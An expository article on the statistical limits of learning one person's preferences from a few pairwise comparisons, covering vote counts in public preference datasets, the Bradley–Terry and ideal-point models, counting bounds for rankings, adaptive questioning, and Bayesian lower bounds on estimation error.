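# Limits on learning individual preferences from a few pairwise comparisons per person

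## The problem and the models used to study it

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. Much of its data consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two items they prefer. Developers of language models collect many such comparisons by having a chatbot write two responses to the same request and asking the user to click the preferred one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes this as a cheap source of huge amounts of data. Developers have mostly combined these clicks into one model of what people in general like. Adapting a system to individuals is harder, because it requires inferring each person's preferences, usually from very few comparisons.

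Suppose a user answered five such questions and chose the shorter response four times. This is weak evidence that she likes brevity, because someone who did not care about length would still pick the shorter response at least four times out of five with probability 6/32, or about 19 per cent. The shorter responses may also have been friendlier, more direct, or simply correct. A click alone does not show whether she chose a response for its content or its presentation, a difficulty that Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call preference attribution in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Even if she does like brevity, five answers do not show how much she likes it, for which requests, or what she would give up to get it.

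Five comparisons per person is a realistic number, since Ryan and colleagues put the usual number available for personalisation at 5 to 15 per user. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports a trial with human users after 5 and 10 comparisons on questions about food, and after 10 and 20 on images. Below, m is the number of comparisons available from one person (the comparison budget) and K is the number of people.

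### How many answers people give

The best-known public source of pairwise comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that this is an average of fewer than three votes per user.

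*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a longer log of 1,795,852 Arena votes from 491,867 voter identifiers. The average was similarly low, at 3.7 votes per identifier, and most identifiers cast fewer than that. On the pairs of models the paper studied most closely, the busiest 1 per cent of identifiers cast 22 per cent of the votes, and the rest averaged about 2.5 each. Over a third of all votes in the log were "tie" or "both are bad", so there were only about 2.3 clear choices per identifier. The identifiers derive from network addresses, so one person may have several and a household may share one.

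Researchers studying individuals therefore discard most of such data. Ryan and colleagues began with an earlier Arena release of 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. They removed over 10,000 users by keeping only those with five or more comparisons. Further filtering for quality and relevance left 131 users, with a median of 7 comparisons each.

The number of votes per user varies across similar sites. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which covers chatbots that search the web, reports 12,652 votes from a user base of 11,650. *3D Arena* (2025), which covers computer-generated 3D objects, reports a mean of 15.2 votes per user but a median of 8.

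Paid studies collect more comparisons from each person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,500 recruits who spent an average of 70 minutes talking to chatbots and rating the responses. They rated up to four responses in the opening turn and two in each later turn. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 19 comparisons per person in PRISM and 67 in its own dataset, Community Alignment.

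| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | about 90,000 | about 240,000 | mean 2.7 | Chiang and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 491,867 identifiers | 1,795,852 | mean 3.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| Search Arena, 2025 | 11,650 | 12,652 | mean about 1.1 | Miroyan and colleagues |
| 3D Arena, to May 2025 | 8,096 | 123,243 | median 8 | *3D Arena* |
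| PRISM, 2023 | 1,500 | 27,172 | median 19 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | median 67 | Zhang and colleagues |

In the last two rows, a "comparison" can involve more than two responses. Annotators for Community Alignment chose one response out of four, which amounts to three pairwise comparisons (the winner against each loser). In PRISM, ratings of four responses yield six pairs. These six pairs carry less information than six separate answers, because four items have only 24 possible orders, while six independent A-or-B answers can come out in 64 ways.

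Researchers can collect more judgements per person when participants agree to longer sessions. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants and gathered 67,821 judgements, about 128 each, in sessions averaging 52 minutes. The judgements included rankings, ratings and hypothetical bids as well as simple choices.

Having many answers per person is also useless for personalisation if nobody recorded who gave them. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in Anthropic's HH dataset, nearly 1,500 each on average, but the release does not link comparisons to annotators. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes preference data with individual identities as exceedingly difficult to collect, and lists Arena and PRISM among the few public datasets with several records per user.

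### Utility, features and ideal points

Inferring a person's preferences from a few answers requires a model of how preferences produce answers. Such models usually start with utility, a number u(A) for how much a person values item A. When the item is a chatbot's response, researchers call this number a reward. Each person has their own utilities, and lasting differences between people are called heterogeneity.

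People also waver. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, builds this in by making the chance of each answer depend on the gap between two utilities:

P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = u(A) − u(B).

A gap of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. At a gap of 1, a person who answers five times independently has about a 21 per cent chance (0.73 to the fifth power) of choosing A every time. Some inconsistency in a short record is therefore normal and need not mean that the person has no real preference. Aiyer and Shao multiply the gap by a constant, the inverse temperature, that sets how decisive people are. Other work drops the noise. Ryan and colleagues, in their formal statement of the problem, assume that the person always chooses the response with the higher utility. Limits proved without noise are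 stronger because they hold even for a perfectly consistent user.

Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, which gives each chatbot one score. Such a model does not distinguish disagreement between two people from inconsistency in one person's votes, and personalisation depends on that distinction.

A model that assigns each item a separate utility is of little use for a chatbot, because the responses are new every time. Five comparisons of ten responses carry no information about an eleventh unless the model relates the responses to one another. The linear utility model does this by describing each item with d numerical features, such as its length, formality and number of examples, written as a vector x. A person has a weight for each feature, collected in a vector w, and the utility of an item is the weighted sum w·x. An answer then depends only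 on w·(x_A − x_B), that is, on the features in which the two items differ. Miroyan and colleagues fitted a model of this type to their users as a group. The weight on response length was 0.334, so a response that is one unit longer on their normalised length scale has about a 58 per cent chance of winning instead of 50, other things being equal.

With language models, d can be very large, because the model's internal representation of a text serves as the feature vector. In one method that Ryan and colleagues tested, this vector had 3,072 or 4,096 coordinates, depending on the size of the language model. No one will answer that many questions, so the method assumes that each person's taste is a blend of a few shared prototypes. These experiments used two prototypes with weights that add up to one, so a single number describes each person. In assumptions of this kind, r is the number of shared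 dimensions, and it matters a great deal whether a small r is accurate for real people.

Linear utility implies that if more of a feature is good, still more is always better. The ideal point model, which *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) traces to Coombs in 1950, avoids this problem. It represents items and people as points in the same d-dimensional space, and a person prefers whichever item is nearer to their own point. For example, someone whose ideal answer is 200 words long prefers 250 words to 100, and also 250 to 400. No linear weight on length can produce both choices. Each choice places the person's ideal point on one side of the boundary halfway between the two items, so a series of consistent choices confines it to a smaller and smaller region.

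All three models assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while they answer. Some evidence supports this for comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that the same voters became 1.9 percentage points more likely each month to reject both answers from a fixed pair of chatbots, but the stronger chatbot's share of clear choices stayed flat in 2024. That result is an aggregate across voters, though, and individual preferences could have shifted in opposite directions.

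### What one might want to learn

The phrase "learning a user's preferences" covers at least four goals, and a budget that is ample for one can be hopeless for another.

The least demanding task is to predict the user's next answer. Personalised reward models, which predict how much a particular user will value a response, are usually tested this way. Researchers hold back some of the user's comparisons and count how many the model predicts correctly. Much of the score may have nothing to do with the individual. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge a sample of 100 conversations without any answers from the original users to guide them. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with those users 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that scores 68 per cent on such data may therefore have learned nothing about individual users.

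Recovering a full ranking takes more comparisons. Twenty candidate responses form 190 pairs. If a user is perfectly consistent, five answers settle at most 15 of them, and only if the answers happen to link six responses into a chain. Even a full ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than the next, so a system cannot use it to weigh a large loss for one person against a small gain for another.

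Recovering the utility parameters, meaning the weights w or the ideal point, is the most ambitious aim in learning one person's preferences. It would let a system rank items the user has never seen and estimate the size of each preference, but it requires estimating d unknown numbers. Wang and colleagues note that a person's ideal point cannot be located if the number of comparisons grows more slowly than d, even when the distance measure is known. The median in Community Alignment is 67 comparisons per person, far fewer than the 3,072 coordinates a feature vector can have.

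Another goal is to learn the population's average utility for each item, or its whole distribution of tastes. Here a large K can partly make up for a small m. Asking 10,000 randomly chosen people to choose between A and B once gives the share who would choose A to within about one percentage point either way, though it reveals very little about any one person. But that share is different from average utility, and one answer per person may not reveal which item has the higher average utility, no matter how many people take part.

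### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A system can fail to reach these goals because it has too little data, or because the data do not depend on the quantity of interest, in which case even an unlimited amount would not help.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data of the given kind would reveal it. The level of a person's utilities is not identifiable under Bradley–Terry. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so every answer keeps the same probability. Forced choices between A and B therefore cannot show whether the user loves both or hates both, however many choices are collected. Zhang and colleagues give a more practical example. A user who writes that she is struggling with a loss may want a reply that draws on her faith. If the model offers her only secular replies, her choices among them cannot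 reveal that preference.

Wang and colleagues consider a model in which people have different ideal points but share one unknown distance measure that gives some features more weight than others. They prove that if the items have no special structure and each person compares at most d pairs, every possible distance measure fits the data equally well, even with infinitely many people.

A single feature (d = 1) is enough to show why. Suppose one response is at 0 and the other at 1, a person's ideal point is z, and M is the shared weight that multiplies squared distance. Suppose also that the person reports exactly how much farther away the response at 1 is, rather than just which response they prefer. The report is M(1 − z)² − Mz² = M(1 − 2z), which equals 1 both when M = 1 and z = 0 and when M = 2 and z = 0.25. Adding more people who each answer one question does not help, because each has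 a different unknown ideal point that can offset the change in M. Asking the same person a second question does help. If they compare a response at 2 with the one at 0, the report is 4M(1 − z), which is 4 for the first pair of values and 6 for the second.

A sample-size lower bound, unlike a non-identifiability result, concerns a quantity that enough data would reveal. It proves that no method can succeed with less data than a stated amount, or achieve an error smaller than a stated amount. A designer can respond to a lower bound by collecting more of the same data, but non-identifiability requires changing the question, varying the items, asking the same person again or bringing in an outside assumption.

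### Lower bounds from two worlds

The standard way to prove that no method will work, including methods nobody has invented yet, is to describe two possible worlds in which the correct conclusions differ but the data look nearly alike. This technique is often credited to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Because a method's conclusions depend only on the data, they must be nearly alike in both worlds, so they will often be wrong in at least one.

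A user compares two responses, A and B, m times, and a method infers from her answers which one she prefers. In World 1 she slightly prefers A and chooses it 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.4. In World 2 she slightly prefers B and chooses A 40 per cent of the time.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the method names A in World 1 and World 2, respectively. It errs with probability 1 − p₁ in World 1 and p₂ in World 2, so the two error probabilities add up to 1 − (p₁ − p₂). Let t be the total variation distance, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any event in the data differs between the two worlds. Since "the method names A" is such an event, p₁ − p₂ is at most t. The error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1 − t, and the larger of them is at least (1 − t)/2.

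With one answer, t is 0.2 and the bound is 40 per cent. With five independent answers, t rises to about 0.37, and every method errs at least 32 per cent of the time in one world or the other. Going with the majority of the five answers achieves this bound, so no method has a lower worst-case error. Getting the error below 5 per cent takes nearly 70 answers about the same pair, which is about as many as the median annotator gave for the whole of Community Alignment. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 270. When the two worlds produce exactly the same data, which is the case of non-identifiability, t is zero at every sample size and the error never falls below 50 per cent.

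Proofs about richer models follow the same plan, often with many worlds instead of two. Choosing the worlds takes skill, because they should differ as much as possible in the quantity being estimated while producing data that are as similar as possible.

The bound of 32 per cent applies to the worse of the two worlds and assumes that the method has no reason to expect either one. This assumption matters for pooling, the use of other people's answers to help infer one person's preferences. Suppose that data from other users show that 90 per cent of people live in World 1. Naming A for everyone, without asking any questions, is then wrong for only 10 per cent of people overall, but it is wrong for everyone in World 2. Asking each person five questions does not change this. Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of World 2 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and five in a row multiply them by 7.6, which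 is not enough to overturn starting odds of nine to one against. A system that minimises its average error would therefore still name A for a user who chose B five times out of five.

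## How many preferences a few answers can tell apart

The user in the two-world example was hard to read because her answers wavered. A user who never wavers can be hard to read too, because a few A-or-B answers have only a few possible outcomes. One answer has two, two answers have four, and m answers have 2^m. If two people with different preferences give the same answers to the same questions, no method can tell them apart from those answers. So m answers can separate at most 2^m possibilities, a limit called the counting bound.

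Choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers does not raise this limit. Such a procedure can be drawn as a decision tree, with the first question at the root, two branches leading from each question, and a conclusion at the end of every path. Different people may get different questions, but a tree that allows m questions per person has at most 2^m ends. Choosing questions partly at random amounts to picking one such tree at random, so the same limit applies.

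### Ten items, five answers

There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to rank ten items. Twenty-one pairwise comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 rankings, which is too few, and 22 can distinguish up to 4,194,304. A system that must learn anyone's full ranking of ten items therefore needs at least 22 answers from some people. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, note that a procedure from 1959 achieves the minimum given by this calculation for every number of items up to eleven, so 22 answers are enough for ten items. For twelve items the calculation gives 29, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that 30 answers are necessary.

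A system that stops after five answers has 32 possible conclusions. If all rankings are equally likely, its chance of naming the right ranking is at most 32 in 3,628,800, or about 0.0009 per cent. Each further answer can at best double that chance. With 15 answers, the top of the range that Ryan and colleagues consider usual, the chance is at most 0.9 per cent. This limit is higher if some rankings are much more common than others, because a system with 32 possible conclusions can then use them for the 32 most common rankings.

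The same argument works for other goals. *Lower Bound Techniques in the Comparison-Query Model and Inversion Minimization on Trees* (2022) states the general form, which is that the number of comparisons needed is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of endpoints a correct decision tree must have. Finding the favourite among ten items has ten possible conclusions, so the counting bound is 4 comparisons. The true requirement is 9, because each of the other nine items has to lose at least one comparison and each answer produces only one loser. The counting bound can therefore be far below the true requirement, though never above it. Since each item other than the favourite has to lose once, five answers can find a consistent person's favourite among six items, but not among seven.

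### What geometry rules out

The figure of 3,628,800 includes every possible order of the ten items. If the items are responses that differ only in length, many of those orders make little sense. For example, someone whose favourite is the shortest response is unlikely to rank the longest one second.

Economists call preferences single-peaked when a person always prefers items nearer their favourite to items farther away on the same side. Either the shortest or the longest item must then rank last, one of the two ends of what remains must rank next to last, and so on. This leaves 2^9 = 512 possible rankings of ten items, so the counting bound is 9 comparisons.

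The ideal point model is stricter because it also ranks items on opposite sides of a person's ideal point by distance. Ten items on a line have 45 pairwise midpoints, which cut the line into 46 intervals. Everyone whose ideal point lies in the same interval has the same ranking. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) gives the general count as 1 + N(N − 1)/2 for N items. With 46 possible rankings, the counting bound for ten items falls to 6 comparisons.

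A system can find the right interval by repeatedly asking about a midpoint near the middle of those remaining and discarding half of them. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, proves that this takes at most 2⌈log₂ N⌉ questions for N items, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In his example, items A, B, C, D and E lie at 0.46, 0.92, 0.42, 0.78 and 0.02, and the person's ideal point, unknown to the system, is 0.52. The person prefers B to E, whose midpoint is 0.47, so the ideal point lies above 0.47. They also prefer A to D (midpoint 0.62) and C to D (midpoint 0.60), so it lies below 0.60. None of the ten midpoints falls between 0.47 and 0.60, so these three answers determine the whole ranking, which is A, C, D, B, E. If the system did not know the items' positions, ranking five items could take 7 answers.

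These reductions in the number of comparisons depend on the assumptions behind them. Conitzer describes a voter who wants a budget as large as possible up to 500 and would accept nothing above it. This voter prefers a budget of 0 to one of 501. The voter's preferences are single-peaked, but distance from an ideal point on the budget scale cannot explain them. If the positions of the items are unknown, assuming single-peaked preferences does not reduce the number of comparisons needed for the first person, since any ranking is single-peaked for some arrangement of the items.

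With two features, the items and the ideal point lie in a plane. The boundary between preferring A and preferring B is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from A to B. Ten items have 45 bisectors, which divide the plane into regions that each correspond to one ranking.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, count the regions with a rule that they take from Coombs. Let Q(N, d) be the number of possible rankings of N items in d dimensions. Then

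Q(N, d) = Q(N − 1, d) + (N − 1) · Q(N − 1, d − 1), with Q(1, d) = Q(N, 0) = 1.

For d = 2 the rule gives 1, 2, 6, 18, 46, 101, 197, 351, 583 and 916 regions as N goes from 1 to 10. For example, a tenth item adds nine bisectors, one between it and each earlier item. The 36 old bisectors cut each new one into 37 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. That adds 9 × 37 = 333 regions to the 583 for nine items, making 916.

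A direct count gives the same result. If no three of the 45 lines met at a point, they would make 1,036 regions. But for any three items, the three bisectors meet at the point equally far from all three items, which reduces the count by one region. Ten items form 120 triples, so the total is 1,036 − 120 = 916. Both counts assume that the items are in general position, meaning that their bisectors have no accidental coincidences, such as two parallel lines.

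Since 916 lies between 2^9 and 2^10, the counting bound is 10 answers instead of 22. The same rule gives the figures for other numbers of features. The last column again assumes all possible rankings are equally likely.

| Features (d) | Possible rankings of ten items | Counting bound | Highest possible chance of naming the ranking after five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 6 | 70% |
| 2 | 916 | 10 | 3.5% |
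| 3 | 10,366 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 19 | 0.009% |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 22 | 0.0014% |
| 9 or more | 3,628,800 | 22 | 0.0009% |

A linear utility over two features is even more restrictive. Only the direction of the weight vector w affects the ranking. As w turns through a full circle, each of the 45 pairs changes order twice, so there are 90 possible rankings and the bound is 7.

When N is much larger than d, Jamieson and Nowak show that Q(N, d) grows like N^(2d) divided by 2^d · d!, so the counting bound grows like 2d log₂ N. This approximation is too high when N is small. For ten items in a plane, it gives 13.3, while the exact figure is 9.8 before rounding up. For 100 items in a plane, the exact bound is 24 answers, compared with 525 when any order is possible.

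This advantage shrinks quickly as features are added. With seven features, the bound for ten items is already as high as it would be without the geometry. *Application of arrangement theory to unfolding models* (Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige, 2010) explains that all N! rankings are possible once d reaches N − 1, if the items are in general position. A language model's 3,072-coordinate representation of a text therefore rules out no ranking of ten responses, or even of 3,000. The geometry helps only if people's tastes depend on far fewer dimensions.

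### Asking only what is still open

A lower bound of 10 does not show that 10 answers are enough. On a line the system can search through the midpoints in order, but bisectors in a plane have no such order. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm works in any number of dimensions:

1. Put the items in random order and begin with one item. The ideal point could be anywhere.
2. Take the next item and consider the pairs that it forms with the earlier ones.
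3. If the bisector of a pair passes through the region where the ideal point may still lie, ask the person about that pair and keep the part of the region that fits the answer.
4. If the bisector misses the region, everyone in the region would give the same answer, so record that answer without asking.
5. Continue until every item has its place.

With Conitzer's five items in alphabetical order, this procedure asks six questions and infers the other four answers. By the time it reaches E, the ideal point must lie between 0.44 and 0.60. Three of E's four midpoints are outside that interval, so the procedure only needs to ask about B against E. Searching the midpoints directly took half as many questions, but that method works only when the items lie on a line.

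Later items need few questions because earlier answers have already narrowed the person's position to a small region. In the plane, the bisector between the tenth item and any earlier item crosses 37 of the 583 regions. If the person is equally likely to be in any of them, the chance that earlier answers leave a given comparison unsettled is about 6 per cent, so the tenth item's nine comparisons require 0.57 questions on average. The same calculation for every item, with equally likely regions at each stage, gives a total of fewer than 11 questions for the complete ranking of ten.

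In general, once s items have been ranked, the chance that a new pair is open is at most a constant times d/s². Each new item forms s pairs, so ranking it takes on the order of d/s questions, and the total for N items grows like d log N. Jamieson and Nowak prove that the average number of questions is of this order, but they do not specify the constant. They also simulated 100 randomly placed items in 1 to 100 dimensions, with 25 runs for each number of dimensions they tried. The number of questions never exceeded twice the counting bound.

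The proof requires known item positions, perfectly consistent answers and equally likely rankings. The last condition is a strange assumption about real users, who may cluster in a few regions and leave most of the others empty. Jamieson and Nowak relax it by showing that if no ranking is more than c times as likely as under equal chances, the average number of comparisons rises by at most a factor of c. But if half of all users shared one of the 916 rankings, c would be 458 and the guarantee would be too loose to be useful.

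A test on people's judgements of how similar 100 sonar sounds were gave much worse results than the simulations. Jamieson and Nowak placed the sounds in a plane, treated each in turn as the ideal point, and ranked the others by similarity to it. Because the judgements could contain errors, they used a version of the algorithm that settles each open question by a vote over related ones. It used 14.5 per cent of all pairs, or roughly 700 questions per ranking, and still got 31 per cent of pairs wrong. The positions in the plane, which came from the full set of similarities, disagreed with 23 per cent of the judgements. The test cannot separate human error from a poor fit of the geometry, but either is enough to raise the number of answers needed far above 24.

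Even with perfect answers, some people must answer many more questions than average. To confirm that a person is in a particular region, the system must ask about every bisector that forms a side of that region, since otherwise the person could be just across the line. Jamieson and Nowak place N items along a parabola and show that one region then has N − 1 sides. With 100 items, a person in that region must answer at least 99 questions, although the counting bound is 24. Such arrangements exist in every dimension from two up, so no algorithm can guarantee that on the order of d log N questions will be enough for everyone.

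### Questions fixed in advance

The savings depend on choosing each question after hearing the previous answer, which a printed questionnaire cannot do. An optician who asks "better or worse?" works this way, as Jamieson and Nowak point out, and finds one prescription among millions in a few steps.

If a person could rank the items in any order, a fixed list of questions must include every pair to guarantee recovering the full ranking. *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using $t$-Comparators* (2024) calls this result probably folklore. Suppose the list omits the pair A and B, and a person ranks these two items next to each other. Swapping them changes no answer on the list, so the answers cannot determine which comes first. Ten items therefore need 45 fixed questions, about twice the 22 that suffice when each question can depend on earlier answers.

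Even when the items are known to lie in a plane, so that only 916 rankings are possible, a fixed list still needs all 45 questions to be sure of everyone's ranking. Each pair's bisector separates at least two neighbouring regions whose people differ only in their answer to that pair, so a list that omitted the pair would not distinguish them.

Jamieson and Nowak show that a random selection of pairs is usually not enough to determine a person's ranking. Each region in d dimensions has at least d sides, and the selection must include the pair that defines each side. For ten items in a plane, m random questions therefore have a probability of at most m(m − 1)/1,980 of determining a given person's ranking. This is at most 1 per cent for five questions and 4.5 per cent for ten. An even chance requires at least 32 of the 45 pairs, and a 90 per cent chance requires at least 43. With many items,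 an even chance requires about 71 per cent of all pairs in two dimensions and 93 per cent in ten.

Logged votes usually resemble answers to a fixed list of questions, because nobody chose the pairs based on the user's earlier answers. A developer working from such a log cannot count on the logarithmic savings. Asking users follow-up questions, as *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* proposes for language models, makes those savings possible. Locating the ideal point itself also takes many fixed questions. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) proves by counting regions that halving the permitted error doubles the number required.

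### Predicting answers without knowing the ranking

The counting bound limits how well a system can learn an exact ranking, but a system may not need an exact ranking. Suppose a person compares ten items in five pairs, with each item appearing once, and assume again that every order was equally likely beforehand. The system then guesses that every winner ranks above every loser.

The system is certain to get the five pairs that the person compared right. Another 20 pairs set the winner of one comparison against the loser of another, and the system guesses that the winner ranks higher. This guess is wrong only if both items in the loser's comparison outrank both items in the winner's, which happens one time in six. The remaining 20 pairs match winners with winners or losers with losers, so the system can only guess at random. On average it gets 5 + 16.7 + 10 = 31.7 of the 45 pairs right, or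 70 per cent, including two-thirds of the pairs it never asked about. It does this with five fixed questions and no geometry, but its chance of naming the full ranking is at most 0.0009 per cent.

Greater accuracy requires more comparisons. *Compression in the Space of Permutations* (2014) shows that when rankings have no structure to exploit, even an approximate ranking of N items, at what the paper calls moderate distortion, takes on the order of N log N comparisons, the same rate of growth as exact sorting. Ailon's adaptive method in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) comes close to that rate. The number of pairs it asks about is on the order of N times a power of log N, and it does nearly as well as if it had the answers for every pair.

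Geometry greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed to predict preferences. Suppose a system has correctly ranked s randomly chosen items out of N. Jamieson and Nowak prove that any full ranking consistent with both the geometry and those s items gets, on average, at most a share of order d/s² of the pairs wrong, where d is the dimension of the space. Doubling s cuts this bound to a quarter, regardless of N.

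Random questions are adequate for predicting most of a person's answers, though they are inefficient for finding the exact ranking. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) cites a general result on learning yes-or-no labels from random examples. For a consistent person with a linear utility over d features, the result implies that predicting all but a share ε of their answers takes on the order of d/ε comparisons in the worst case, regardless of the number of items. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, that is roughly a few dozen answers for two features and tens of thousands for 3,072.

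## What noise and missing directions leave unknown about one person

A system can predict most of a person's answers without knowing what she values, which is harder to learn. Suppose her utility is linear in d features, with weights w. Her answer to a comparison of responses A and B then depends only on w·Δ, where Δ = x_A − x_B is the difference between their features.

### Directions that no answer tests

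Suppose there are three features: length, formality and number of examples. In one comparison, A is one unit longer than B and has one more example, so Δ = (1, 0, 1). In another, A is one unit more formal than B and has one more example, so Δ = (0, 1, 1). Ana likes length and formality equally and does not care about examples, so her weights are (1, 1, 0). Ben cares only about examples, so his are (0, 0, 1).

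Ana and Ben both have a utility gap of 1 in both comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each chooses A 73 per cent of the time, so asking the same two questions a thousand times would not tell them apart. They differ on a comparison where A is longer and more formal but has fewer examples, with Δ = (1, 1, −1). Ana's gap is 2 and Ben's is −1, so she chooses A 88 per cent of the time and he chooses it 27 per cent of the time.

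The direction (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to both of the original feature differences. In general, m comparisons supply m feature differences, which span at most m dimensions, so if m is smaller than d, at least d − m independent directions are perpendicular to all of them. Adding any multiple of such a direction to w changes no utility gap and therefore no answer probability. Ten comparisons with 50 features leave at least 40 directions untested. With 3,072 features, even 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, leave at least 3,005. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help, because each question still adds at most one direction. The comparisons can also test far fewer than m directions. If extra examples always increase in proportion to extra length, no number of comparisons can separate a taste for length from a taste for examples.

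A fitting program will still print a number for every weight. In the untested directions, that number comes from the prior, the distribution of weights the system assumed before seeing any answers. If the prior treats the weights as independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, the estimate in those directions stays at zero and the uncertainty does not shrink. Methods that penalise large weights act like a zero-mean prior. A prior can also include correlations, for instance that people who like examples tend to like length. Answers about examples then shift the estimate for length, but only because of the assumed correlation. Correlations learned from other people's answers can be more accurate than guessed ones.

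### The information in one noisy answer

Noise also limits what the system learns in the directions that the questions do test. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability of the data changes as the unknown weights change. To calculate it for one comparison, let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 if she chooses B, and let p be her probability of choosing A. The log of the probability of her answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Under the Bradley–Terry model, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) as the utility gap rises, so the derivative of this expression with respect to w simplifies to (y − p)Δ. The Fisher information is the average of this vector's outer product with itself. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information in one answer is

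p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ,

where ΔΔᵀ is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is Δᵢ times Δⱼ. This matrix contains information about the direction Δ and nothing about directions at right angles to it.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the person is equally likely to choose either response. It falls to 0.197 at a utility gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. With feature differences of the same size, a question she finds easy, with a gap of 3, therefore gives less than a fifth as much information about her weights as an evenly balanced one. A small change in her weights noticeably changes the probability of each answer to the balanced question, even though any single answer is as random as a coin toss. If she already chooses A 95 per cent of the time, liking it somewhat more would make her choose it only slightly more often.

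### How much uncertainty must remain

The Cramér–Rao bound is the best-known way to turn information into a limit on accuracy, but in its usual form it covers only unbiased estimators. That excludes most methods suited to small samples, which deliberately pull their estimates towards a prior. The bound also requires an invertible information matrix, and the matrix is not invertible when m is smaller than d.

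The van Trees inequality, which dates from 1968, avoids both problems by averaging the error over the prior. Gassiat and Stoltz (2024), in *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam*, prove it for any estimator, biased or not, under very weak conditions. For a single weight it takes this form:

average squared error ≥ 1 / (information in the prior + average information in the answers).

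The proof takes the log of the joint probability of the weight and the answers, differentiates it with respect to the weight, and multiplies the result by the estimator's error. Integration by parts shows that this product averages 1 for any estimator. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared error times the average squared derivative, which is the total information, is therefore at least 1.

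A normal prior with variance 1 on a single weight has information 1. Each answer about a feature difference of one unit adds at most 1/4, so four answers add at most 1. At least half of the prior variance therefore remains after four answers.

For d weights, Bouchard, Renaux and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound with an Application to Covariance Matrix Estimation*, give the matrix version. The total squared error is at least the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the inverse of the combined information matrix. Suppose that the weights are independent standard normal variables and that no feature difference is longer than 1. The bound then follows in four steps:

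1. The prior contributes the identity matrix, and the total variance before any answers is d.
2. Each answer contributes a matrix with trace p(1 − p)|Δ|², which is at most 1/4. The trace for m answers is at most m/4.
3. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of the answers' average information, the remaining error is at least the sum of 1/(1 + λⱼ). For a given total, this sum is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which makes each at most m/(4d).
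4. The remaining error is therefore at least d/(1 + m/(4d)). Dividing by d gives the share of the prior variance that must remain:

share remaining ≥ 1 / (1 + m/(4d)).

With 50 features, at least 95 per cent of the variance remains after 10 answers, and at least 50 per cent after 200.

| Features (d) | 5 answers | 10 answers | 67 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 23% | 9% |
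| 50 | 98% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 3,072 | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

When the questions form a fixed list and m is smaller than d, the bound can be tightened slightly, because m answers can test at most m directions. At least d − m directions keep their full variance, and the others keep at least 80 per cent of theirs on average. The share of variance remaining is therefore at least 1 − m/(5d), or 96 per cent for 10 answers and 50 features. Even if the person reported her exact utility gap instead of choosing, 80 per cent would remain, because 40 of the 50 directions would be untested. The remaining variance above that 80 per cent is due to noise and the coarseness of a yes-or-no answer.

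These figures depend on the assumed scale. With standard normal weights and feature differences of length at most 1, utility gaps are typically around 1 or less, so the person often contradicts herself. If her gaps were three times as large, the bound for a fixed list of ten questions would fall from 96 to 86 per cent, but it cannot fall below 80 per cent however decisive she is.

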